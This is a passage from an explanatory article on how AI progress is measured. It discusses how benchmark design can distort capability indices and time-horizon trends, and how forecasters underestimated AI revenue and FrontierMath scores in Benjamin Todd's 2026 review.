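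He is more worried about the benchmarks. Researchers design new tests to distinguish between the models available at the time. If each new test covered a narrower range of ability than the last, models could climb the index steadily while hardly improving, and if each covered a wider range, a real acceleration could look like a straight line. The formula can tell these cases apart only by assuming that benchmark curves differ only in position and steepness. The time horizon relies on tests from the same period, so the tests could be causing the 2024 speed-up in both measures.

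Unequal steps alone are a weaker objection to that speed-up, because a smooth distortion of the axis can bend a straight line but cannot create a sudden change of slope on a particular date. However, Epoch AI's comparison did not clearly distinguish a sudden change from a gradual bend, the kind a distorted axis would produce.

Some forecasts don't need an interval scale. For example, the date when a model will complete half of the tasks that take people a month is well defined even if an added hour of task length doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Lewis's argument applies when someone uses that date to make a claim about general ability, or treats the 3.6-month doubling time as the speed at which AI itself improves.

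### How forecasters did

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

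Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was also too low, although he was more optimistic than most. He predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. On the logistic scale that the ECI uses, with a_b set to 1, his forecast was 3.5 units too low, which is more than the gap between a model that scores 27% and one that scores 88%. Percentage scores follow an S-shaped curve, so a straight line extended from the slow early part will be far too low a year later.

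The misses in Todd's review are not independent. Faster AI progress overall would raise both benchmark scores and revenue, so many of the low forecasts may reflect a single mistake about the rate of progress. The company leaders' better record over 18 months may partly reflect their usual optimism, which happened to suit the period.
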